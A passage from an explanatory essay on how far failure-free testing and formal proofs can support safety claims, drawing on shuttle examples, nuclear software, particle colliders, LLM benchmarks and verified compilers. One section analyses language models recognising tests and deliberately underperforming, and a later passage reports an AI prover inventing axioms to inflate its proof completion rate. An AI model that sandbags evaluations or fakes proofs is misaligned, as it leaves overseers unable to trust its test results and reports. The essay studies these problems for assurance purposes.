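| 1 in 100 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
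| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

The right-hand column would suit a regulator who started with even odds that the model was safe and thought that releasing an unsafe model was 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay.

Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds within a fixed budget. If testers can run 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. The choice of hypotheses has only a small effect on this threshold, since comparing the suspect model with a perfectly safe one would lower it to about 1 in 144,000. The number of prompts matters more. Developers could use machines to write millions of them, although near-copies would add little evidence.

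Kaur also defends benchmarks against critics who think they are nearly worthless. If a model's harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean run through AdvBench's 520 prompts shifts the odds toward 0.5% by a factor of nearly 14. Even a run with one harmful output would favour the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five on average.

Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. Suppose a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then raises the odds that a model is safe by a factor of 9. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would provide no evidence, so testers need to know both success rates. To measure the rate against unsafe models, they need a reference model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that developers routinely build such models but almost never report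 the success rate they measure on them.

Sample size is only one of Kaur's three conditions for validly inferring behaviour in use from test results. The test inputs must also represent real use, and good behaviour must carry over to inputs outside the test set. A model may refuse a harmful request in one form but comply when someone puts it in the past tense or in another language. Testing more prompts in the original form would not reveal this, however many were added.

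### Independence

All these sample sizes are for independent trials. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examined what happens when an assessor is not quite sure that tests are independent. Their model has two parameters, the pfd x and the probability λ that one failure follows another. If λ equals x, the tests are independent. If λ is 1, every result repeats the one before it, so a system that passes its first test passes them all. The chance of passing every test is then 1 − x, however many tests there are, so a system that fails on 1 demand in 100 would have a 99% chance of passing a million tests.

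Salako and Zhao then had their assessor assign a 5% probability to the test results being positively correlated, and calculated the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's beliefs. As failure-free tests accumulated, this confidence rose to a peak, then fell towards zero.

A simplified version for the shuttle shows why. Suppose the assessor begins with three possibilities:

- The shuttle is safe, with a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 trips (60% likely).
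- It is unsafe, with a rate of 1 in 1,000, and the trips are independent (35%).
- It is unsafe, but something about the test makes a clean record almost certain (5%).

| Clean trips | Probability that the shuttle is safe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 75% |
| 4,000 | 88% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| 30,000 | 37% |

The first few thousand trips nearly rule out the second possibility. As more trips pass without a collision, a faulty test becomes the better explanation, because even the safe shuttle should have had about three collisions in 30,000 trips.

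The fall depends on the assumption that no shuttle is perfect. If the assessor thought that the shuttle might never collide with anything, a long clean record would also support that possibility. Salako and Zhao report preliminary results that allow for this possibility, and in them doubts about independence matter much less.

Engineers can sometimes achieve independence through the system's design. The protection software in a nuclear plant normally resets after each reactor shutdown, so it starts every demand in the same state. But a restart does not always clear everything. Ladkin and Littlewood note that Linux does not clear part of its memory at start-up and uses the contents to seed its random-number generator.

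Ladkin and Littlewood also ask what counts as one trial. For an operating system, they argue that the only plausible trial is a complete run from start-up to shutdown. If a customer had logs of 100 million failure-free hours and each run lasted 1,000 hours, the logs would contain 100,000 trials.

The same problem affects tests of language models. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model tends to respond to these prompts similarly. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey research, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

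In its report on Claude 2, Anthropic described sampling five answers to each of 328 prompts and said that four of the prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the failure rate per prompt from this, but not the rate per answer, which is what a user would experience. For one of the four prompts, about half of the sampled answers were bad.

### Stationarity

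Every bound so far also assumes a constant failure rate. Butler and Finelli note that if the rate changed during a mission, testers would have to estimate it separately for each point in time, which would take even longer.

Developers are the most common cause of change. Littlewood and Strigini consider a program that is fixed after it fails in testing. Most models of software reliability assume that the fix works, but it might introduce a new and worse fault. The surest way to find out is to run the new version for a long time. When the software fails, testers of nuclear protection systems therefore correct it and start testing again from zero.

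If the shuttle's developers updated its software after trip 2,000, only the last 1,000 of its 3,000 trips tested the current version. Those trips support a bound of 3 in 1,000. An operator who still claims 1 in 1,000 assumes that the update did no harm. That assumption may well be true, but it needs its own evidence, such as a comparison of the old and new code.

### Coverage

Let d be the share of real use that lies outside everything the tests sampled. Within the rest, n clean tests bound the failure rate at 3/n. The tests give no information about the outside share, where the system might fail every time. The bound on the overall failure rate is therefore:

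(1 − d) × 3/n + d

Suppose that 1% of the shuttle's future trips will be on ice and that none of its 3,000 test trips were. The bound is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01, or about 1.1%, which is eleven times the naive figure. More test trips in dry weather would hardly help, because they can't bring the bound below 1%. But if engineers could show that the shuttle collides on at most a tenth of icy trips, the bound would fall to 0.2%.

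Sometimes the tests include every kind of situation, but in the wrong proportions. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives an example with 3,000 failure-free tests spread over five classes of demand. The rarest class makes up 0.2% of expected use, so it receives six tests. If the expected mix is right, the 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure per demand is 0.1%.

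Now suppose that the rare class makes up 10.2% of actual use. Six failure-free tests can only show that the system fails on fewer than 39% of such demands, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. The bound is now forty times the original 0.1%, although no test failed. Bishop and Povyakalo show that 300 extra tests of the rare class would lower it to 0.22%, and that 300 extra tests of every class would return it to 0.1%.

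Given these results, Ladkin and Littlewood's requirement that the old and new profiles be identical can be relaxed, since engineers can calculate the effect of a mismatch and add tests to guard against it. Ladkin and Littlewood also go too far in saying that exactly the same inputs must occur in future as in the records. A sample has to come from the right distribution, but it doesn't have to contain every future case, just as a pollster doesn't have to interview every voter. The hidden maintenance mode they describe is still a problem, because engineers can add tests only for classes of demand they have listed, and the customer didn't know this one existed.

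Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts for testing language models with 9,089 real user queries. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is limited evidence because the benchmarks imitate attackers, and most users aren't attacking anything. A better comparison would need a large collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none that is public.

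### The test oracle

Suppose the oracle detects only a share c of failures. A clean record of n tests then bounds the rate of failures it can detect at 3/n, so the bound on the rate of all failures is 3/(cn). If the shuttle's attendant misses half of all collisions, 3,000 clean trips support a bound of 1 in 500. If the attendant never notices one kind of collision, the record gives no bound on how often that kind happens.

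For some systems, the oracle can easily judge whether a test succeeded. Each simulated emergency in a test of a reactor protection system should end with the reactor shutting down, and anyone can see whether it did. Judging whether a chatbot's answer is harmful is much harder, and the result also depends on the rule for judging. Kaur notes that a stricter judge, who also counts borderline answers as harmful, would find a higher harm rate. The rate for a category of harm could then be high enough for a benchmark of practical size to be informative, but the benchmark would measure a broader kind of harm.

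Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, add that doubts about the oracle and the specification are likely to be linked. If the shuttle's specification does not count a scraped bollard as a collision, the attendant's instructions probably don't either, and no number of trips will expose the omission. Littlewood and Wright also assume, for simplicity, that their tests match real use perfectly, which they call unrealistic.

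### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a brake, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Kaur cites *AI Sandbagging* (2025), by van der Weij and colleagues, as evidence that language models can deliberately underperform on evaluations, and concludes that the problem is "not hypothetical". Evidence that models can do this does not show how often they do it in ordinary safety tests, but even a modest chance that they do affects any estimate of risk based on failure-free tests.

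If an unsafe model recognises a share g of the n test prompts and behaves well on those, only the other (1 − g)n prompts test it. If it recognises 90% of AdvBench, 52 prompts remain. If it recognises every prompt, it is as certain to pass as a safe model, and the likelihood ratio is 1 for a benchmark of any size. This is the third possibility in the shuttle example, a test that almost guarantees a clean record.

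Recognition also undermines independence, because a model might infer that it is under test and then follow one policy throughout. All the results would depend on that policy, which Kaur shows would limit how much testers could learn from any combination of tests. Reference models don't solve the problem, because if the reference model behaves naturally and the target recognises the test, the success rate that testers measure on the reference model will be too high for the target.

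The clean results contain no information about g, so testers have to estimate it another way. They can also make tests harder to recognise by drawing prompts from real use, which removes clues in the wording. But a model that acts through software tools might still detect that its actions have no real effects.

### Factors that nobody listed

The best argument for testing is that a trial of the real system includes whatever factors are present, even those its developers overlooked. The shuttle's developers had not thought of approaching pedestrians or brake lag, so the guarantee omitted them, but both were present on the test trips.

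If the 3,000 failure-free trips were a random sample of real use, the bound they give on the failure rate covers the combined effect of all the unlisted factors, however many there are. A proof gives no comparable bound on the effect of conditions missing from its model.

Tests miss very rare causes of failure, even when there are many of them. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

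Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station shows that the method can be useful for more modest claims. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the software in the station's main protection system was originally required to have a pfd of 1 in 10,000. Experts could not agree that the quality of the development process and their analysis of the code supported this figure. Assessors reviewed the rest of the plant and found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough. After the reactor was licensed, testers put the software through 5,000 simulated demands, and the results supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

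Those tests ran the real software, so they could expose programming faults that nobody had listed. But the emergencies were simulated using a model of the plant, so the tests left out any event that the model left out. Testers who use a simulator therefore lose part of the advantage of testing and rely on some of the assumptions of a world model.

Random sampling can ensure that some of the statistical assumptions hold. If a developer draws test prompts at random from a log of real requests, the sample represents that log even if nobody lists the kinds of request it contains. The draws are also independent, even if similar requests came in clusters. The developer still has to assume that future requests will resemble the logged ones, that the log is complete and that the oracle correctly identifies failures.

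### Hidden by habit or by nature

When people leave statistical assumptions unstated, it is often out of habit. According to Bishop and Povyakalo, IEC 61508 lists five conditions for this kind of test: the test data have the same distribution as real demands, the runs are independent, failures can be adequately detected, there are more than 100 tests, and none fail. The first three are the assumptions of coverage, independence and a correct oracle.

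Kaur offers a 22-entry template for reporting red-team results. The entries include what counts as one trial, how many answers the testers sampled per prompt, how strongly the results were correlated and how much the prompts differed from each kind of real use. Developers already have the information that most of the entries need. Yet in a preliminary review of nine public reports on AI models, Kaur found only one measure that came with both an exact count of harmful results and an exact number of trials. None of the reports gave the correlation between results.

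A template can't remove the whole difference between the two kinds of argument. An inspector can check the assumption "The shuttle brakes at 4 m/s² or more" by measuring the braking. "Future trips will resemble the test trips" is just as explicit, but an inspector would have to ask in what respects. The operator can name some, such as weather, crowds and time of day, and log each of them. Inspectors could then check the log, but the list of factors might be incomplete, like the developers' list for their proof.

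## How doubt about assumptions limits a guarantee

Probability theory offers a way to calculate how much it matters that a proof's list of assumptions might be wrong or incomplete.

Suppose engineers prove that the chance of a disaster is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this figure is only the chance of disaster if the engineers' argument is sound. Let X stand for the disaster and A for the argument being sound, which requires every assumption to hold, whether or not anyone wrote it down. The overall chance of disaster is then:

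P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given A. It is the only one of these quantities that the proof supplies.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption fails, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it does. The second term is then 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, and the first adds about one in a billion. The overall risk is therefore about ten thousand times the proven figure. Halving the chance that an assumption fails would reduce the overall risk by about half, while improving the proven bound to one in a trillion would reduce it by about 0.01%.

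Doubt about an argument can lower the estimate as well as raise it. With the same two guesses, a calculated risk of 10% would fall to 9.991%. But when the calculated risk is close to zero, almost any value of P(X|not A) is higher, so doubt raises the estimate. This also applies to proofs that a disaster is impossible, because they make the first term zero but leave the second unchanged.

### Theory, model and calculation

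Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws in an argument into three groups. The general theory may be inadequate, the model may apply it badly to the case at hand, or the calculation may contain a mistake. "Adequate" means true enough for the purpose. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculation is correct.

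Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years. His theory was flawed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the Earth. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the relevant physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

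A theorem prover helps only with the calculation, but the shuttle developers' error was in the model, which left out moving pedestrians. The missing lithium was the same kind of error.

Ord and colleagues looked at error rates in published science and hospitals to estimate how often arguments fail. Journals had retracted about 1 in 16,000 papers in a large biomedical database. One research group estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals don't retract every flawed paper, so serious flaws are probably more common than that. Hospital staff, who have good reason to be careful, get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors.

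Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, uses such error rates to suggest that a safety assessment might have a 1 in 10 or 1 in 100 chance of being wrong. The 1 in 10 figure has weak support, because it counts individual results, and most of the errors were rounding or copying slips that need not change a paper's conclusion. Rates from biomedical papers also don't apply directly to a machine-checked proof. But they make it very hard to defend a claim that the chance of being wrong is as small as one in a billion.

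### Two particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on arguments about whether physics experiments could destroy the Earth. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened, critics feared that it might create strangelets, hypothetical particles that could convert ordinary matter into more strangelets. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year.

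That analysis took about 30 steps. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the dispute, reports that a separate team first gave a bound of 1 in 5,000 under one set of assumptions. After a critic pointed out problems, the team revised the bound to 1 in 50,000.

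In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a more basic flaw in the cosmic-ray argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. After correcting for this effect, they concluded that the risk was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original bound.

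At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the main worry was black holes. Johnson describes how the case for safety changed as its assumptions came into doubt:

- In 1999, physicists gave an assurance that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole.
- In 2001, two teams showed that the LHC might do so if certain assumptions held.
- In 2003, a group at CERN, the laboratory that runs the LHC, concluded that any black holes would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, an effect that no experiment had confirmed.
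- In 2004, a pioneer of the theory of black-hole evaporation questioned whether Hawking radiation exists.
- In 2008, Giddings and Mangano published a new analysis that did not depend on Hawking radiation alone.

The 2008 analysis had three layers. The first is that black holes should decay quickly. The second is that if they don't, they could be dangerous only if they shed electric charge quickly, which current physics suggests a stable black hole could not do. The third is that even if stable black holes could shed charge quickly, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. An error in one layer would not invalidate the others, so Ord and colleagues consider the combined argument much stronger than any one layer.

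Ord and colleagues still thought that the argument should not settle the matter. Suppose society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths in a world of 6.5 billion people. The chance that the argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, P(X|not A), would then have to be below 1 in 6.5 million. Even if only 1 in 10,000 such arguments had a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody could justify a figure that low without a further argument.

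The two colliders also show why stating an assumption matters. CERN's 2003 report stated its reliance on Hawking radiation, so when an expert questioned the theory a year later, readers could tell which safety argument the doubt affected. The original cosmic-ray argument omitted the fact that observers can exist only where planets survive, and no one noticed the gap for years.

### How doubts add up

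Most guarantees depend on several assumptions, and an assessor may have a little doubt about each. An assessor's doubt about a claim is one minus the probability they give it. Adams and Levine state the basic theorem that the doubt about a validly drawn conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of ten assumptions, the doubts add up to 10%, so the assessor can be at least 90% sure that all ten hold.

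Adding the doubts gives the worst case, in which no two assumptions ever fail together. If the ten assumptions were independent, the probability that all of them hold would be 0.99¹⁰, or about 90.4%. If they always held or failed together, that probability would be 99%.

If ten assumptions each have a 99% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false, P(not A), could be as high as 10%. The risk of disaster this adds is P(not A) multiplied by the chance of disaster when an assumption fails. If that chance is 1 in 100, the added risk is at most 1 in 1,000.

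*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the bound to a claim that a developer would take an AI system offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack. The developer would have to detect the attack, revise its safety case and shut the system down, each by a deadline. For illustration, the researchers gave these steps probabilities of 60%, 90% and 80%, and also allowed for doubt about the conditions that connect the evidence to the claims. The doubts added up to more than 100%, so the bound gave no confidence in the claim. Multiplying all the probabilities, as if they were independent, gave about 20%. Overall confidence of 95% would have required a probability of about 99.3% for each of the seven items in the argument.

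A side effect of this rule is that developers can claim more confidence by listing fewer assumptions. A developer who lists ten assumptions, each at 99%, can claim about 90% confidence, while one who lists only three can claim 97%. If both systems depend on the same ten conditions, the second figure is seven percentage points higher only because it leaves out the doubt about the unlisted conditions.

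In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) no longer recommend adding doubts or multiplying probabilities for general use, because the confidence calculated in these ways falls as an argument grows, largely regardless of its structure. They propose newer methods that depend on how the claims are related. But a proof needs all its assumptions, so the sum of the doubts about them is still a valid worst case for the proof.

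Doubt can also build up over time. In their proposal for guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most e at each step. If a proof based on that model covers n steps, they conclude that the real system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ. For e = 0.0001, the results are:

| Steps | Per-step formula | Sum of doubts |
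|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | 0% |
| 100,000 | less than 0.01% | 0% |

If one shuttle trip counts as a step, 1,000 steps take only 20 days. The formula assumes that the chance of an error at each step is at most e, whatever happened before. Without that assumption, the only guarantee certain to hold is the one found by adding up the doubts, and it reaches zero at 10,000 steps.

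Some errors don't accumulate this way. A model with a permanent gap, such as the missing pedestrians, is as wrong on the first trip as on the thousandth. P(not A) then stays the same, but P(X|not A) rises over time because each trip is another chance for the gap to cause a collision.

### Probabilities for a written list

An assessor can give each stated assumption a probability and trace its effect on the result. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors or outside experts do this for every assumption in a safety case. Some of the probabilities are personal judgements, but past records can inform others, such as the chance that several sensors fail at once.

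The next table does this for the shuttle, using invented figures. Each assumption's contribution is the chance that it fails on a trip multiplied by the chance of a collision if it fails.

| Stated assumption | Chance it fails | Chance of collision if it fails | Collisions per million trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brakes at 4 m/s² or more | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Detects the object within 0.5 s | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 20 |
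| Sensors can see 6 m ahead | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 100 | 5 |
| Travels at 5 m/s | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 |

The total is at most 36 collisions per million trips. Weak braking is the most common failure by far, but late detection contributes twice as much risk, so the developers should work on detection first. They could not have learned this from the proof, in which all four assumptions are equally necessary.

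Bloomfield and Rushby give an example in which the weak point is the test oracle. Their argument for a program's correctness listed "correct oracle" as an assumption with no evidence behind it. When they gave it a probability and traced the effect, they found that a faulty program would pass its tests about 33% of the time. Requiring a specification that testers could easily check reduced this to 13%. The numbers were made up, as they admit, but the exercise showed where more evidence would help.

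Suppose that people walk towards the shuttle on 1 trip in 20, and that 1 in 500 of those trips ends in a collision. That adds 100 collisions per million trips, nearly three times as many as the four stated assumptions together. The developers' table had no row for this risk, so they had no reason to estimate it. The operator's record would probably not have revealed it either, because at a total of 136 collisions per million trips, the shuttle would have about a two in three chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision.

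The developers could add a final row, "nothing is missing from this list", and give it a probability too, but they could not work out that probability from the other rows. Ord and colleagues note that no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed, since that would take a further argument at a higher level. The developers could look at how often similar lists outside their own case have turned out to be incomplete. This would give them a rough average for lists of that kind, but they could not use it to identify what was missing from theirs.

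The US nuclear safety regulator, the NRC, uses the term "completeness uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a model leaves out. Its guidance separates this from uncertainty about the model's numbers and about the model itself. In an earlier draft, the NRC included phenomena that nobody has yet recognised in this category. Its approach to such gaps includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action.

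*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* points out that monitoring has the same difficulty. A developer who can't predict new kinds of attack may promise to watch for them, but can't be sure of recognising an attack that nobody has imagined. To estimate the remaining risk, the developer would need to know something about such attacks. The paper suggests emphasising resilience more, so that the damage stays limited whatever the cause.

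### When the probabilities are guesses

One objection is that P(not A) is itself a guess. Ord and colleagues agree that accurate values are very unlikely to be available, but argue that rough ones are enough to change how people should interpret very small risk estimates. In their example, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster given a flaw raise a reported risk of one in a billion to about one in a million. Even someone 90% sure that this way of adjusting the risk is wrong should put it at about one in 10 million, a hundred times the reported figure.

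The conclusion of the worked case at the start of this section is similarly robust. If each of its two guesses could be ten times too high or too low, the risk would lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000. Even the lowest value is 100 times the proven figure. But the range is far too wide for a regulator to use in deciding whether to approve the system. The formula is therefore much more useful for showing that a tiny figure is not credible than for finding a replacement.

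Bloomfield and Rushby give an example for each side of the wider dispute over such numbers. Decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently before the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba, and a number might have prevented the confusion. Managers relied on numerical risk estimates before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, although engineers had serious concerns about its seals in cold weather.

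A second objection is that a failed assumption need not lead to disaster. The hospital shuttle still stops in time if it brakes at 3.6 m/s², and the corrected argument for the New York collider gave a lower risk than the flawed one. The formula allows for this through P(X|not A), but that factor is usually the harder one to estimate.

Some people worried that the formula would rule out everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a disaster, and that a disaster seems just as likely if someone holds on to it. This reply implies that critics need some reason for the value they give P(X|not A). Critics of the colliders had a reason, because physicists themselves had described how strangelets or black holes might do harm.

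Engineers can also reduce P(X|not A) directly. A soft bumper on the shuttle would make serious injury less likely no matter which assumption failed, including one nobody had thought of.

### The same limit on the trip record

The formula applies equally to statistical claims. For the shuttle's 3,000 trips, let A mean that all the statistical assumptions, such as stationarity and coverage, hold. Suppose an assessor would then treat the upper bound of 1 in 1,000 as the chance of a collision on the next trip. The assessor has a 5% doubt about A, and thinks that the chance of a collision would be 1 in 100 if A were false. The overall chance is:

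0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00145, or about 1 in 690

The doubt raised the estimate by less than half, whereas in the worked case a much smaller doubt multiplied the proven figure by ten thousand. The estimate from the trip record rose less because the record supported a much weaker claim. If the operator collected 3 million trips without a collision, the statistical bound would fall to one in a million, but the overall chance would still be about 1 in 2,000. Further trips would not lower the overall chance unless they gave the assessor a reason to revise the 5% or the 1 in 100.

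Bishop and colleagues derive a similar limit without having to guess what happens when a claim is false. Suppose an expert has doubt x that a system's probability of failure on demand is below y. In the worst case, the system always fails if the claim is wrong, so the chance of failure on the next demand could be as high as:

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

The resulting figure can never be smaller than the doubt x. To justify 1 in 1,000 as a safe figure by arguing that the true value is below 1 in 10,000, an expert would have to be 99.91% sure of the stronger claim.

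Failure-free operation soon lowers the bound. An expert who is 99% sure that the probability of failure per demand is below 1 in 2,000 starts with a worst case of 1.05%. After 50 demands without a failure, this falls to 0.057%, because those demands rule out a system that always fails. The bound cannot fall below 1 in 2,000 unless the expert also says how likely the smaller values are, for example by giving some probability to the system having no faults at all. The calculation also depends on the usual assumptions about the operational profile and the test oracle, so doubts about them still apply.

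The shuttle's guarantee rules out collisions as long as its assumptions hold. With the same 5% chance that an assumption is false, and the same 1 in 100 chance of a collision if one is, the overall chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000, compared with 1 in 690 for the trip record. The guarantee would lose this advantage if the chance that any assumption is false, listed or not, reached 14.5%.

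## What happens when proven systems are tested

An assessor guessing how likely a proof's assumptions are to fail can learn from systems that already have proofs. Researchers have tested compilers, server software, cryptographic code and neural networks that had been proved correct or safe, and have usually found faults. A fault might be in the part the proof covered, in an assumption the developers had written down, or in one they had not.

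### A proved compiler

A compiler translates the source code programmers write into instructions a processor can run. CompCert, a compiler for the C programming language, comes with a computer-checked proof that the instructions it produces behave as the source code requires.

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled programs and compared the outputs. A compiler whose output differed from the others was probably wrong, so they didn't need to know the right answer.

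"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes three years of testing that uncovered more than 325 bugs, including some in every compiler tested. Six bugs made CompCert, a formally verified compiler, silently produce wrong code. All six were in the front end, the part that reads the source code, which the proof did not fully cover. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor. One PowerPC instruction has room for only a 16-bit number, but the model omitted this limit because the developers expected the assembler to reject anything larger. The assembler did reject it, so no faulty program resulted.

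CompCert's proof covers the middle of the compiler, which rearranges code to make it run faster. Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in this part of a compiler, and it found them in every compiler they tested except CompCert. They spent about six CPU-years testing CompCert, and by early 2011 they could no longer make its newest version produce wrong code. The other compilers serve as a control group, which makes this unusually good evidence that a proof can remove faults. The evidence doesn't cover all of C, since Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings or recursion.

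*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) lists later bugs in CompCert and two variants of it. Many were in unproved code that prints the final instructions or expands them into simpler ones. One variant, for example, printed "and" where it should have printed "not-and".

The model used in the CompCert compiler's correctness proof contained false statements. The proof relies on a file that lists which registers (the processor's own storage slots) each operation overwrites, and for several operations the list was incomplete. CompCert apparently never kept anything important in the unlisted registers, so the errors did not lead to wrong code. But a developer could have added an optimisation that did use them, completed the proof and released a compiler that produced wrong code.

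### Three distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes that keep copies of data on several servers. The developers of IronFleet and Verdi had set out to prove that the copies behave like a single server. Chapar's developers had proved a weaker property, that no user sees an effect before its cause.

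The researchers read the code and used a fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program random or damaged input. Theirs duplicated network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious errors from the operating system. They found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the thin unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and disk.
- Three were in the tools that ran the proofs.
- Two were in specifications.

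None of the bugs found in the proven systems were in the protocols, the rules by which the servers keep their copies consistent, although the researchers spent more than eight months looking. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four unproved systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals because the unproved systems are larger and have many more users.

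Some of the assumptions that failed had been stated in writing. Chapar's servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicate could overwrite newer data, so that a user saw a reply but not the message it answered. Chapar's developers responded that their guarantee holds if the communication conditions in their model hold, but their own unproved code violated those conditions.

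Verdi's programmers seem to have made assumptions without noticing. One piece of code expected a single read from the network to return a whole request, and the server crashed when a read returned only part of one. The proof did not cover memory use. When a server that had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind tried to catch up, the server helping it ran out of memory while running code generated from the proved part of the system.

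The worst tool bug was in IronFleet's build program. If the prover crashed, the build program reported that the proof had succeeded, even when the code being checked asserted something false.

IronFleet also had a gap in its specification. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the code that ignores duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew that the specification did not cover duplicates and did not consider this a bug. They added a comment to the code to document this previously unstated limit.

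### Programs that AI wrote and proved

In 2026, ten AI agents built lean-zip, a version of the compression software zlib, and proved it correct in Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte with lean-zip and then decompressing it returns the original data.

kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how an AI agent then fuzzed lean-zip 105.8 million times. It found no memory errors in the proved code, but it did find two bugs that the proofs did not cover. One was in lean-zip itself. The part that opens archive files, which nobody had proved anything about, crashed when a forged 156-byte file claimed to contain an enormous amount of data. The same trick caused a memory overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program uses and every proof about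 one takes for granted.

The fuzzers found no crashes or memory errors in the proved code. This result is encouraging but narrow, because the fuzzers did not check for wrong output and Lean's design prevents many memory errors even in programs without proofs. The theorem also covers only data that lean-zip has compressed itself, whereas attackers supply their own files.

The kernel, the small program that checks a proof, can have bugs too. In July 2026, an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, passed Lean's checks because of a kernel bug, according to the Lean developers' account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving a report of the bug. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a bogus proof that Lean had marked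 as checked.

Monniaux and Boulmé argued in 2022 that people were very unlikely to exploit such a bug by accident. That is less reassuring when an AI system tries thousands of proofs and keeps whatever passes. One remedy is to check each proof with several kernels, and Lean (2026) lists alternative kernels that other programmers have written independently.

AI provers can also add assumptions of their own. *CryptoProver*, a system described in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), writes proofs for existing cryptographic code. An early version reported completing 97.1% of the proofs for one library, but an audit found that 11 of those proofs depended on axioms the AI had invented. The developers had forbidden such axioms only in the AI's instructions, so after the audit they added automatic checks.

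*Vero* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written verified software, gives some idea of how often specifications are wrong. AI agents tried to prove that the benchmark's specifications were false or contradictory, and exposed 38 defects in 9 of its 43 projects. Several of these defects were caused by a missing condition on the inputs.

Even a proof about every possible input can leave gaps in coverage. *Pre-QED* (2026) gives an example in which a test program opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. The prover shows that this program can't crash on any input up to 64 MB. But the library that the program calls has a memory error, which appears only in a sequence of calls that the program never makes.

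### Proofs that nobody had checked

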